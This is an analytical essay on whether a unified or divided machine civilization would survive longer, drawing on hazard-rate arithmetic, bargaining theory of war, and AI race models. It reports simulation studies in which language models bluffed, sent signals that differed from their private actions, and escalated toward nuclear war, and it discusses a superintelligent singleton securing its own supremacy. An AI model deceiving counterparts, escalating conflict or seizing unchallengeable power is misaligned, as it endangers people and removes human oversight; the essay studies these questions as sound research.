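# Would a unified machine civilization outlast a divided one?

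## What a singleton is and what it means for a civilization to last

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A multipolar society has several independent powers and no authority above them. A civilization of artificial minds could take either form, but the dangers would differ. Factions can fight, while a single ruler can make a mistake that nobody else can correct. Which form would last longer, over spans of up to billions of years, bears on both the future of any machine civilization descended from ours and which alien civilizations still exist.

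Writing about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) argued in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence is artificial. He estimates that the oldest civilizations could be about seven and a half billion years old, and he expects almost any technological society to become a machine civilization within about a thousand years of entering the computer age. His claim depends on how long machine civilizations last. If the biological phase lasts a thousand years and the machine phase a billion, only one civilization in a million is biological at any given time.

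That result depends on the assumption that the machine phase lasts a billion years. If it lasted ten thousand years, about one civilization in eleven would be biological, and if it lasted one thousand, half would be. Dick argues for the long figure on the grounds that machines can repair themselves, tolerate vacuum and radiation, and pass on everything they know to their successors. Those are good reasons to think that a machine can last, but weaker reasons to think that a society of machines will, since durable machines could still destroy one another. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) treats longevity as a condition, stating that if machine intelligences commonly outlast their creators, a randomly chosen observer is more likely to be artificial. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, thinks it reasonable to assume that any existing alien intelligences have already become machines,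 but that assumption leaves open how long the machines last.

### One agency at the top

The word singleton comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

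Many arrangements would count as a singleton. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could thwart its plans. Two other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same values, those values and the cultures holding them would together count as an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense. So would a self-enforcing moral code. Such a code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can easily check on each other, the remaining agents benefit from joining, and the code can spread until everyone obeys it.

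A singleton may contain a huge variety of agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal state does, and those agents may themselves decide what the whole does. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as a ban on war, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve among themselves. He also warns that a singleton makes a civilization's whole future depend on a single power.

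The definition is most sensibly read as saying that a singleton can prevent the threats to its existence that it faces at a given time, though it may lose this power later. If it could by definition prevent *any* threat, it could never fall, and there would be no need to ask whether it would last. Bostrom also seems to allow that a singleton could lose this power, since he writes only that one "might be perpetually stable" once formed.

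Whether a government is a singleton also depends on who else is within its reach. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach, but the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect each other. A government could therefore stop being a singleton without any change at home, because a distant colony had grown strong enough to refuse its orders.

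International relations scholars call the multipolar condition anarchy. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) defines this as the absence of a supreme authority that can use force to settle disputes or enforce law. It does not imply disorder. Jebari and Adler use the term "world system of governance" for both a centralized world state and a voluntary union of sovereign states, because they expect either one to make great wars less likely. Only the world state is clearly a singleton, because a union whose members can leave and rearm remains multipolar, however peaceful it may be.

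This vocabulary comes from human politics, and machines may have other motives. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggest that territoriality and the drive to expand, which natural selection gave to living things, lose their relevance once evolution is no longer biological. The definitions would still apply if they are right, because they depend on who can overrule whom and not on their motives for doing so.

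### Decision centres and physical sites

Unity of command is different from concentration in space. A decision centre is a body that can choose its actions without another's permission, wherever its hardware is. A site is a place where hardware or backups sit. The number of decision centres can vary independently of the number of sites. One government might keep its machines and archives around a thousand stars, and a dozen hostile powers might share a single planet, as the nations of Earth do now.

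The distinction matters because having many sites and having many powers protect against different dangers. Spare sites protect a civilization when an asteroid or an exploding star destroys one of them, whether one power owns them or many do. They may not protect it against a bad order from the top, because a thousand sites under the same power may all carry it out.

Distance does tend to increase the number of decision centres, though. In June 2025 a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considered "Dyson Minds", hypothetical swarms of computers that would draw power from the surroundings of giant black holes. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, report that signals would take about ten minutes to cross a swarm around a Sun-like star, but days to years to cross one around a giant black hole. They suggest that this delay may matter more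 than energy supply in determining whether the swarm works as one mind or as a looser federation of sub-minds. In the loosest arrangement they describe, clusters of computers orbiting the same object would sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete, so what looks from a distance like one site would contain many decision centres.

A swarm can have a single authority even when communication within it is slow. Curtis and colleagues also describe a layered design, in which fast local controllers handle immediate tasks while a slower layer shapes their goals over long periods. Whether such a swarm is a singleton depends on whether the slower layer can reliably correct or replace a local controller that disagrees with it. If it can, the swarm still has one highest authority, even though that authority acts slowly.

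### What exactly is supposed to last

Three different things might persist: machine minds of some kind, the political order they live under, and the goals that order serves. Almost any combination of these could persist without the rest.

Human history shows that a political order can end while civilization continues. Dick argues that the rise and fall of individual civilizations doesn't show that civilization is short-lived, as people often claim, because terrestrial civilization as a whole has lasted five thousand years despite the fall of empires. A war among machine factions could likewise end a balance of power, or break up a singleton, while leaving plenty of machines to carry on under a new order. An order could also outlast its civilization. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Singleton* points out that a singleton need not support a civilization at all and might obliterate one on coming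 to power.

A civilization's goals may not last as long as its government, or may outlast it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than that of any particular regime or individual. One of his examples is the liberal values in the United States Constitution, which have survived in modified form for over 250 years and could, if later institutions built on them, far outlast the country that adopted them. Conversely, a dictator with a secure hold on the world might reflect and adopt new goals while the regime stayed in place. Writers on the subject use the term lock-in for a state in which some important feature of a civilization has become very unlikely ever to change. The physicist Jess Riedel says in *what is lock in* that a singleton run by artificial general intelligence has locked in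 its values if those values are stable. This condition is needed because a single ruler's values can still change.

Which of the three matters depends on who is asking. An astronomer looking for signs of other civilizations cares whether machine minds of any kind survive, and need not care how they are governed. Someone who wants a particular good society to last cares about its goals. The claim that singletons last longer may be true of the order but false of the minds. A singleton might keep one government for a hundred million years and then lose everything at once, while a multipolar society might go through ten thousand governments in that time and survive.

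### The arithmetic of lasting

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something which has lasted so far will end. As Toby Ord explains in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the chance of surviving to a given date falls exponentially with the total hazard accumulated by then. If the rate is a constant *h*, the chance of lasting *T* years is e^(−*hT*). A civilization with a constant hazard rate that has survived a million years is no more likely to survive the next year than it was to survive its first.

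For an even chance of lasting a billion years, *hT* must equal the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, which gives a rate of roughly 7 in 10 billion per year. Jebari and Adler borrow an estimate from Ord's earlier work that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of disaster within a thousand years would be 84 percent, and the yearly rate would be about 2.6 million times too high for an even chance at a billion years. Even a rate of one in a million per year, which most people would consider very safe, leaves a chance of e^(−1000), which is effectively zero.

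A singleton's total hazard rate is the sum of its rates for rebellion, shared faults, slow decay and anything else that could end it. The total for a multipolar society is a similar sum that includes war. Over a billion years, survival depends mostly on the largest rate, so eliminating one danger helps little if another remains at one in a million a year.

The picture changes if the rate keeps falling. Take a civilization that is a thousand years old and currently faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year. Its prospects depend almost entirely on what that rate does next:

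| Hazard rate from now on | Lasts another 1,000 years | Another million years | Another billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 37% | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| Falls in inverse proportion to age | 50% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Halves every century | 87% | 87% | 87% |

In the bottom row, nearly all the danger lies in the first few centuries. The total hazard over all future time is finite, so the chance of lasting forever stays above zero. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) works through a similar case, in which each year's risk is about 60 percent of the previous year's. The chance of surviving forever then equals the chance of surviving two and a half years at the first year's risk. The middle row shows that a falling hazard may not be enough, because there it falls too slowly for the total to stay finite.

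Making copies is one way a rate could fall in practice. Eubanks imagines data on a drive that has an even chance of surviving each year. If the owner adds one more drive every year, in an independent location, and rebuilds any that fail, the data has about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. But any constant risk of losing every copy at once, however small, reduces the long-run chance to zero.

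A ruling group might manage something similar with power. Leaders could secure ten years in office, use them to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on, a process Forethought's essay calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage carries a 5 percent chance of failure, the chance of getting through the 27 stages needed to pass a billion years is about one in four. That is high for a regime that began with ten secure years, but it still tends to zero as the stages continue unless the risk per stage also shrinks. The essay also allows that several powers, rather than a singleton, could keep a stable balance indefinitely if conditions stayed defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory was much easier than taking it.

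Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would permanently reduce humanity's risk of extinction, but they concede that their argument may not hold over a billion years.

Age can also be a misleading sign that a civilization has become safer. Suppose half of all machine civilizations face a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year and half face one in ten billion. After a hundred thousand years, practically all the survivors belong to the safer half, so the average hazard among them has fallen sharply even though no civilization has become safer. Ord shows that an observer who is uncertain about a constant hazard rate will likewise lower their estimate of it as a civilization survives, and that this is enough to produce the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with long pasts to have long futures. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies this pattern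 to alien technology. If the expected remaining life of a technological emission is proportional to its age, lifetimes follow a power law, and a few last far longer than the rest. That assumption comes from human technology and may not hold. According to Ord, the Lindy effect eventually fades if the hazard rate is certain to exceed some fixed minimum.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls it an open question but judges it "more likely true than not". He argues partly from history, since social organization has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, a trend that points towards a single unit. He also argues that better surveillance and lie detection would help a central authority, and that a decisive lead in artificial intelligence might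 let one agency stop all others from catching up. Cryptography, however, might make strong central control harder.

The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because it has so far only replaced small rivals with larger ones and has never gone from a few powers to one. Specialists disagree about whether that last step can happen. Jebari and Adler cite Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state is inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years, and John Mearsheimer, who thinks oceans make it too hard for any state to dominate the globe. Jebari and Adler think Mearsheimer is too pessimistic, since modern forces can reach much further than the British Empire's could.

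Bostrom's hypothesis is about whether a singleton will form, and one that is likely to form might still be likely to break. The hypothesis still affects the comparison, because it implies that Earth's multipolar order will probably end in some kind of unification. If the members of a multipolar order unite or one of them wins peacefully, the order ends but the machine minds survive, so only violent endings count against a divided civilization.

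## Why machine factions might go to war

War between independent powers is the danger that most clearly separates a multipolar society from a singleton. It is less clear why machines intelligent enough to foresee the harm of a war would ever fight one. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) posed the same puzzle about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would eventually produce.

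Some wars happen because leaders are irrational, and others because the leaders who order them leave soldiers and citizens to suffer the harm. Fearon concluded that war could break out even between rational powers that suffer the harm themselves, for reasons that greater intelligence would not automatically remove.

### The deal that both sides should prefer

Suppose factions A and B dispute a stake worth 1, such as the energy output of a star. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and whoever wins, A loses *a* and B loses *b* in the fighting. War is worth *p* − *a* to A, so A should accept any larger share. It is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so B should accept any division that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Any share for A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is therefore better for both than war.

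Fearon calls the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range. Its width is the two sides' combined cost of war, *a* + *b*. In his example, two sides dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning it all, and war costs each of them $20. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The result rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides disagree about it. Neither side can be so fond of risk that it prefers an even chance of getting everything or nothing to being sure of half. The stake must be divisible. The result doesn't require goodwill, so two factions that cared only about their own territory would still have a deal available.

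Fearon measures the losses from war relative to the stake. The loss of a thousand factories is large in a quarrel over one asteroid but small in a quarrel over a galaxy, so the range of deals that both sides prefer to war narrows as the stake grows. He also argues, against a common view, that anarchy is not enough to explain war. The lack of a higher authority explains why nothing stops rivals from fighting, but not why they fail to find a deal that both prefer.

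### Hidden strength and bluffing

One reason bargaining can fail is that each side knows things about itself that the other does not. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and war would do 0.1 of damage to A. A thinks the damage to B is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3. B would yield at most a share of 0.55 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. If A demands 0.55, it gets 0.55. If it demands 0.8, it has an even chance of getting 0.8 and an even chance of a war worth 0.4 to it (0.5 minus the damage), which averages 0.6. A therefore demands 0.8 and accepts a 50 percent risk of war, even though a peaceful deal was possible in both cases.

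B could try to prevent this by telling A how much it would lose from a war. But if B would lose a lot, it would gain by claiming otherwise, so A has no reason to believe what B says. Fearon shows that, in a model of this kind, announcements that carry no penalty change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. Actions such as mobilizing an army are easier to believe because a weaker or less determined power would hesitate to take them. But they often work by creating a real danger of war.

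The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 followed this pattern. Japan's chief of staff gave his country about an even chance of winning, while Russia's leaders were almost certain of victory and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved. They could not easily correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

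Such ignorance may fade with time. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that bluffing and secrecy explain long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting each side usually understands the other's abilities and determination. Machine factions that had been neighbours for a million years might also know each other very well. They would still have to worry about recent inventions and about causes of war that don't depend on secrets.

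### The promise that a rising faction cannot keep

A commitment problem occurs when a deal would benefit both sides but one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. This often happens when one power is about to overtake another.

Suppose two factions divide a stake worth 1 in every period. One faction is declining and would win a war with probability 0.7 today, but only 0.4 from the next period on. The winner of a war would take the whole stake from then on, but fighting would leave each side 0.1 worse off in every period. Fighting today is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per period on average to the declining faction.

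If the declining faction waits, the riser can give it at most the whole stake today, worth 1. From the next period on, the declining faction could get only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per period by fighting, so the riser needs to concede only 0.3 per period to keep the peace. Over two periods, waiting yields 1.3 and war yields 1.2, so it waits. Over ten periods, waiting yields 3.7 and war yields 6.0, so it attacks.

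A permanent deal could leave both factions better off than war. If the riser conceded 0.65 in every period, the declining faction would get more than the 0.6 it expects from war, and the riser would keep 0.35 instead of the 0.2 it could expect from fighting today. But once the riser is strong, nothing stops it from cutting the declining faction's share to 0.3, and both sides know this in advance. In Fearon's account, the declining power attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack.

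The rising faction might concede more than the minimum. Once strong, it could get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting, so it would never accept less than 0.5, but it might settle for exactly that and leave the rest to the declining faction. The table gives the declining faction's total under each assumption.

| Periods it plans for | Fight today | Wait, and later receive the minimum (0.3) | Wait, and later receive the most the riser would give (0.5) |
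|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 300.7 | 500.5 |

A faction losing power to a rising rival does better by going to war if it plans to last at least three periods and the rival concedes the minimum. If the rival concedes the maximum, the threshold is six periods. The longer the faction plans to last, the less a temporary concession can make up for a permanent loss of power.

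Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of how interacting AI systems can fail, that artificial agents cooperate better in some repeated dilemmas when they care more about future rewards. In a repeated game, a player who cheats today can suffer for it tomorrow. But the loser of a war that settles everything has no chance to retaliate, so caring about the future makes victory more valuable.

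Powell emphasizes that large, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones, but how rapid a shift is depends on how far ahead the parties plan. Suppose the odds shift steadily over a thousand years, the declining faction receives the entire stake throughout, and the rising faction concedes the maximum afterwards. On the figures above, a declining faction that plans more than five thousand years ahead still does better by fighting. A shift that seems very slow to a human government could be abrupt for a mind that plans a million years ahead.

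Whether rivals go to war also depends on whether the damage would be permanent. In Fearon's model, each side suffers the losses from war only once, so a sufficiently patient power can almost ignore them. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction *d* of all future benefits. If the declining side can claim everything above the minimum the rising side would accept, very patient rivals fight when the shift in the probability of winning, multiplied by 1 − *d*, exceeds *d*. With a shift of 0.3, they fight if war would destroy less than about 23 percent of future benefits.

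Machines that can rebuild would often fall below that threshold. If a war halted all production for ten thousand years, they would lose only 1 percent of a million-year future. But a one-in-four chance that war destroys everyone is an expected loss of a quarter of the future, however long that future is. Long-lived factions should therefore be deterred much more by the risk of annihilation than by enormous damage they could repair.

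The example leaves out several things that could keep the peace. It assumes that both sides know the odds, value every part of the stake equally, and care as much about the distant future as about today. It includes no third faction that might help the weaker side, and no way for the rising faction to limit its own growth. Fearon notes that a rising power can avoid an attack by handing over some of the sources of its new strength. European states did something similar, called "compensation", when a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

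How much these wars would shorten a machine civilization's life depends on whether more than one power survives them. Suppose that a dangerous shift in power comes once every ten thousand years, that one shift in a hundred leads to war, and that one war in a hundred kills every mind. If several powers always survive the other wars, the civilization's chance of lasting a billion years is about 1 in 22,000. But in the two-faction models, the winner takes everything and becomes a singleton. The civilization would then face the one-in-a-hundred risk only once, and its later survival would depend on how long a singleton lasts.

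### Surprise attacks and stakes that cannot be shared

A commitment problem can also arise between rivals whose strength is not changing, if whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter either of them, because the victim would not survive to retaliate.

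Suppose either of two factions would win a war with probability 0.65 if it attacked first, and each would lose 0.1 of the stake's value by fighting, whoever won. Each then needs a share of at least 0.55 to prefer peace to a surprise attack. These shares add up to 1.1, so no division of the stake can satisfy both. In general, no stable division exists when the advantage of striking first, here 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, exceeds the combined loss from war, here 0.2.

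Fearon doubts the advantage of striking first has caused many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but their countries had been at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the range of workable deals, which makes bluffs and mistakes more likely to lead to war.

Machine factions would probably compete for energy, matter and computing hardware, and whoever gained these would be better placed to demand more. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which such competition never leads to war if small concessions cause only small changes in military strength. The side making demands can then take a little at a time, always leaving the other just willing to yield. War becomes a danger when one concession sharply shifts the odds of winning, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, if war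 would destroy a tenth of the stake, it becomes certain only when a single concession shifts those odds by at least 11 percentage points.

Other stakes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to divide. Fearon accepted this as a possible cause of war, though he thought it rare, since rivals can offer payments or take turns. He mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause. If A would win a war with probability 0.7, the two sides could hold a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.7. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a war, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser of the lottery may go to war anyway, which is another commitment problem.

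All of these arguments treat each faction as a single decision-maker, but a machine faction may contain many minds with different interests. Powell shows that internal politics can then cause a war that the faction as a whole should avoid. Suppose that two evenly matched factions face a war that would destroy a tenth of the stake. The leaders of one faction get nine-tenths of its share if they stay in power and one-tenth if they lose power. They have an even chance of staying in power under peace, but a 90 percent chance after a victory. The faction as a whole should accept any share of the stake above 0.45, but its leaders would demand about 0.74. The other side would rather fight than concede more than 0.55.

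### Which causes machines would escape

Machines might solve some of these problems better than states can. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, draws on this theory of war to study how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. For example, rivals that both trusted a simulator could settle a dispute with a simulated war and avoid the losses of a real one. They would need to agree on what forces each side has, and the loser would need to accept the result.

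Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* examines which causes of war would remain for artificial general intelligences (AGIs). Two AGIs might copy themselves and let each other inspect the copies. If inspection could reveal how much a faction feared war and which promises it would keep, that faction would have much less reason to bluff. Some AGIs might even build a joint successor designed to carry out a treaty, though it is unclear whether such arrangements could last.

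Inspecting a faction's program would not show what weapons it has. A faction could offer an honest copy of its program for inspection while hiding a fleet behind a distant moon or running a different program there. Clifton also suggests that the behaviour of a very complex civilization may be impossible to summarize. Learning how willing it is to fight might require computationally demanding simulations of what it would do in many situations, and even then an inspector might be unable to confirm that the information was genuine.

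Complete openness could also be dangerous. A faction that revealed the location of all its hardware would prove its strength but also give its rival a list of targets. Hiding backups makes bargaining harder because it conceals strength, but it also deters surprise attacks because the victim might survive and retaliate. Clifton's partial solution is to let the inspecting copies report only what the parties need to reach a deal. They might report the odds of victory without revealing a secret weapon that affects those odds.

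Copying could make power shift much faster. States need decades to raise and train a larger population, whereas a machine faction can duplicate a trained mind as soon as it has hardware to run it on. If a faction with a third of all computing power doubled its hardware twice while its rival added none, it would have two-thirds. But hardware is easier to transfer than a population or an industrial tradition, so a rising machine faction might find it easier to give away part of its new strength. The commitment problem would remain wherever the rival could not verify the transfer.

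Speed is a less certain danger. Hammond and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated traders probably didn't cause the crash, but they made it worse, and they acted too fast for people to intervene easily. The crash is a serious warning about machines that people supervise. But factions made up entirely of machines could negotiate as quickly as they could fight, unless their weapons acted faster than the minds that had to authorize them.

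Being better able to make binding commitments would not necessarily bring peace either. Hammond and colleagues describe this ability as useful for both promises and threats. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were killed or disabled. A machine that reliably carries out its threats may deter attackers, but it may also respond to a false alarm that a human would have questioned.

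Clifton also warns that rivals may commit to incompatible demands. Two factions might each commit to fight unless they receive 60 percent of a stake, each expecting the other to settle for less. Both commitments are credible, so the factions go to war. Perfect honesty doesn't remove the problem, because each side may have to choose its commitment before it learns the other's. Factions could reduce the risk by adding a fallback rule that triggers a second round of bargaining if their commitments clash. Clifton adds that small improvements in credibility could make matters worse by encouraging more threats.

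Finally, some machines might want conflict. A spiteful faction would count its rival's losses as gains, so it would accept fewer deals. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely, but notes that competition can favour milder forms, because an agent judged on its relative score benefits from harming others. Even if machines lose the territorial drives of living things, as Ćirković and Bradbury suggest, competing for survival could give them new ones.

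These points suggest that mature machines would avoid many wars caused by ignorance of each other's intentions, but fewer of those caused by shifting power. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that bargaining failures come from the parties' incentives and so may persist as AI systems become more capable. Clifton notes that early AGIs might be able to start destructive wars before they can inspect one another or design more trustworthy successors. If the abilities arrive in that order, a multipolar society that survived this stage could face a lower hazard rate from war afterwards, although very complex civilizations might still be unable to verify each other's intentions.

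### Crises simulated with language models

Researchers have begun to put AI systems into simulated conflicts, with discouraging early results. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models controlled eight imaginary nations. All five models tested showed some escalation, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. In another 2024 test, by Piatti and colleagues, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases.

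*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by the war scholar Kenneth Payne, describes a more elaborate study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

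The models bluffed and reasoned at length about each other's beliefs, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Some did reduce the level of violence. Threats more often led opponents to escalate than to comply. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, and 86 percent of the games ended in a knockout. Deadlines changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games against other models but only 33 percent of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75 percent. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat.

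This is good evidence that strategic skill alone does not lead an AI system to settle, but very weak evidence about powers that might exist in a million years. The models had learned from human writing and were playing roles loosely based on the Cold War, so they may have been reproducing human ideas about how such leaders behave. Every game also had a winner, and a player that cares only about winning has no compromise to accept, whereas Fearon's puzzle arises because both sides can gain from a deal.

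Payne also found that conflict escalated faster when both players had a record of doing what they signalled. This fits Clifton's warning that greater credibility can make threats more dangerous. But the players could not make binding promises, so the experiment tested only a reputation for carrying out threats, which is a poor substitute for a treaty that neither side can break.

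## What arms races and colonization races cost

Even rivals that never fight may build weapons that cancel each other out, rush dangerous inventions, and use the energy of whole stars to reach the next star first. A singleton could avoid most of this because it has no rivals. Whether this would help it last longer is less clear, since a civilization can waste most of what it has and still survive.

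### How much rivals spend to beat each other

Economists often study this waste with a contest model associated with Gordon Tullock. Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, such as an unclaimed star. No rival gets its spending back, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a rival spends *x* and everyone together spends *X*, its expected gain is *Vx*/*X* − *x*. It should increase its spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so *X* = *nx*, and each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value.

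Two rivals therefore use up half of the prize between them, and ten use up 90 percent. Each of the two rivals spends a quarter of the prize for an even chance of winning, which they could also have had by spending equally tiny amounts. But if one cut its budget to almost nothing, the other could win nearly every time while spending little.

These figures depend on strong assumptions: spending has no use except to win, the rivals don't mind risk, and all of them are equally good at turning money into a chance of victory. Unequal rivals waste less. If one side's spending counts for nine times as much as the other's, the two together waste only 18 percent of the prize's value. Rivals waste more if a small lead in spending nearly guarantees victory, and in the worst case they waste the prize's full value.

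On average, the rivals together never use up more than the prize is worth, because a rival that expected to end up worse off by competing would stay out. This kind of waste is therefore unlikely to cause extinction. If ten factions fought over the output of a Sun-like star and used up 90 percent of it in the fight, they would still have roughly two trillion times as much power as humanity uses now.

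Rivalry can also change how competitors spend their resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a fixed pool of resources shifts toward speed when an AI industry is more fragmented. If this leaves less for safety, the rivals may risk losing much more than the prize they are competing for.

### Trading safety for speed

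*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

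A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners, and raising it always makes the race safer. Reducing enmity also helps. Extra teams usually add to the danger. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2:

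| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when the teams know least. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting a precaution would change the result, so it has less reason to take the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can calculate how much safety it must give up to deter the second team from trying to overtake. It sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3, and it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

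There are exceptions. When capability matters little (low *µ*) and enmity (*e*) is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

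Later work suggests that the effects of information are more mixed. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, but the race becomes dangerous if they discover that they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning.

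### When danger restrains the racers

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. It models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is bad enough compared with losing, each state does better to pause whatever the other does. If it is mild enough by comparison, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both may be willing to pause but unable to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races.

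The risks machine factions take in a race would depend heavily on how they expect the winner to treat the losers. A faction that could live comfortably under a rival's rule for a billion years has much to lose from a shared catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down. A faction that expects the winner to delete it has little reason to do so, because catastrophe is hardly worse for it than defeat.

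Rivals may also restrain themselves if they can see and respond to each other's moves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that continually choose how fast to advance their technology, while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

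The outcome depends on the size of that risk. Suppose a firm's profits grow at rate 2 as its own technology advances at full speed and shrink at rate 1 as its rival's does, while safety improves at half of full speed. If the hazard rate from racing is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain restraint. Above 1, a firm no longer gains by racing against a rival that always races, and restraint can hold. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint, and they can sustain restraint with the threat that if either speeds up, both will race from then on.

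Patience helps here if the danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, because patient firms care more about later hazards. For a declining power, patience has the opposite effect, giving it more reason to attack before its rival grows stronger. Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety levels only once and can't respond to each other, which helps explain why ignorance looked so much safer there.

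The result for low risks is bad news for a civilization that hopes to last a billion years, because a hazard of one in a million per year is far too high for that but could easily be too small to make rivals slow down. The main hope is that the rivals would run out of things to invent.

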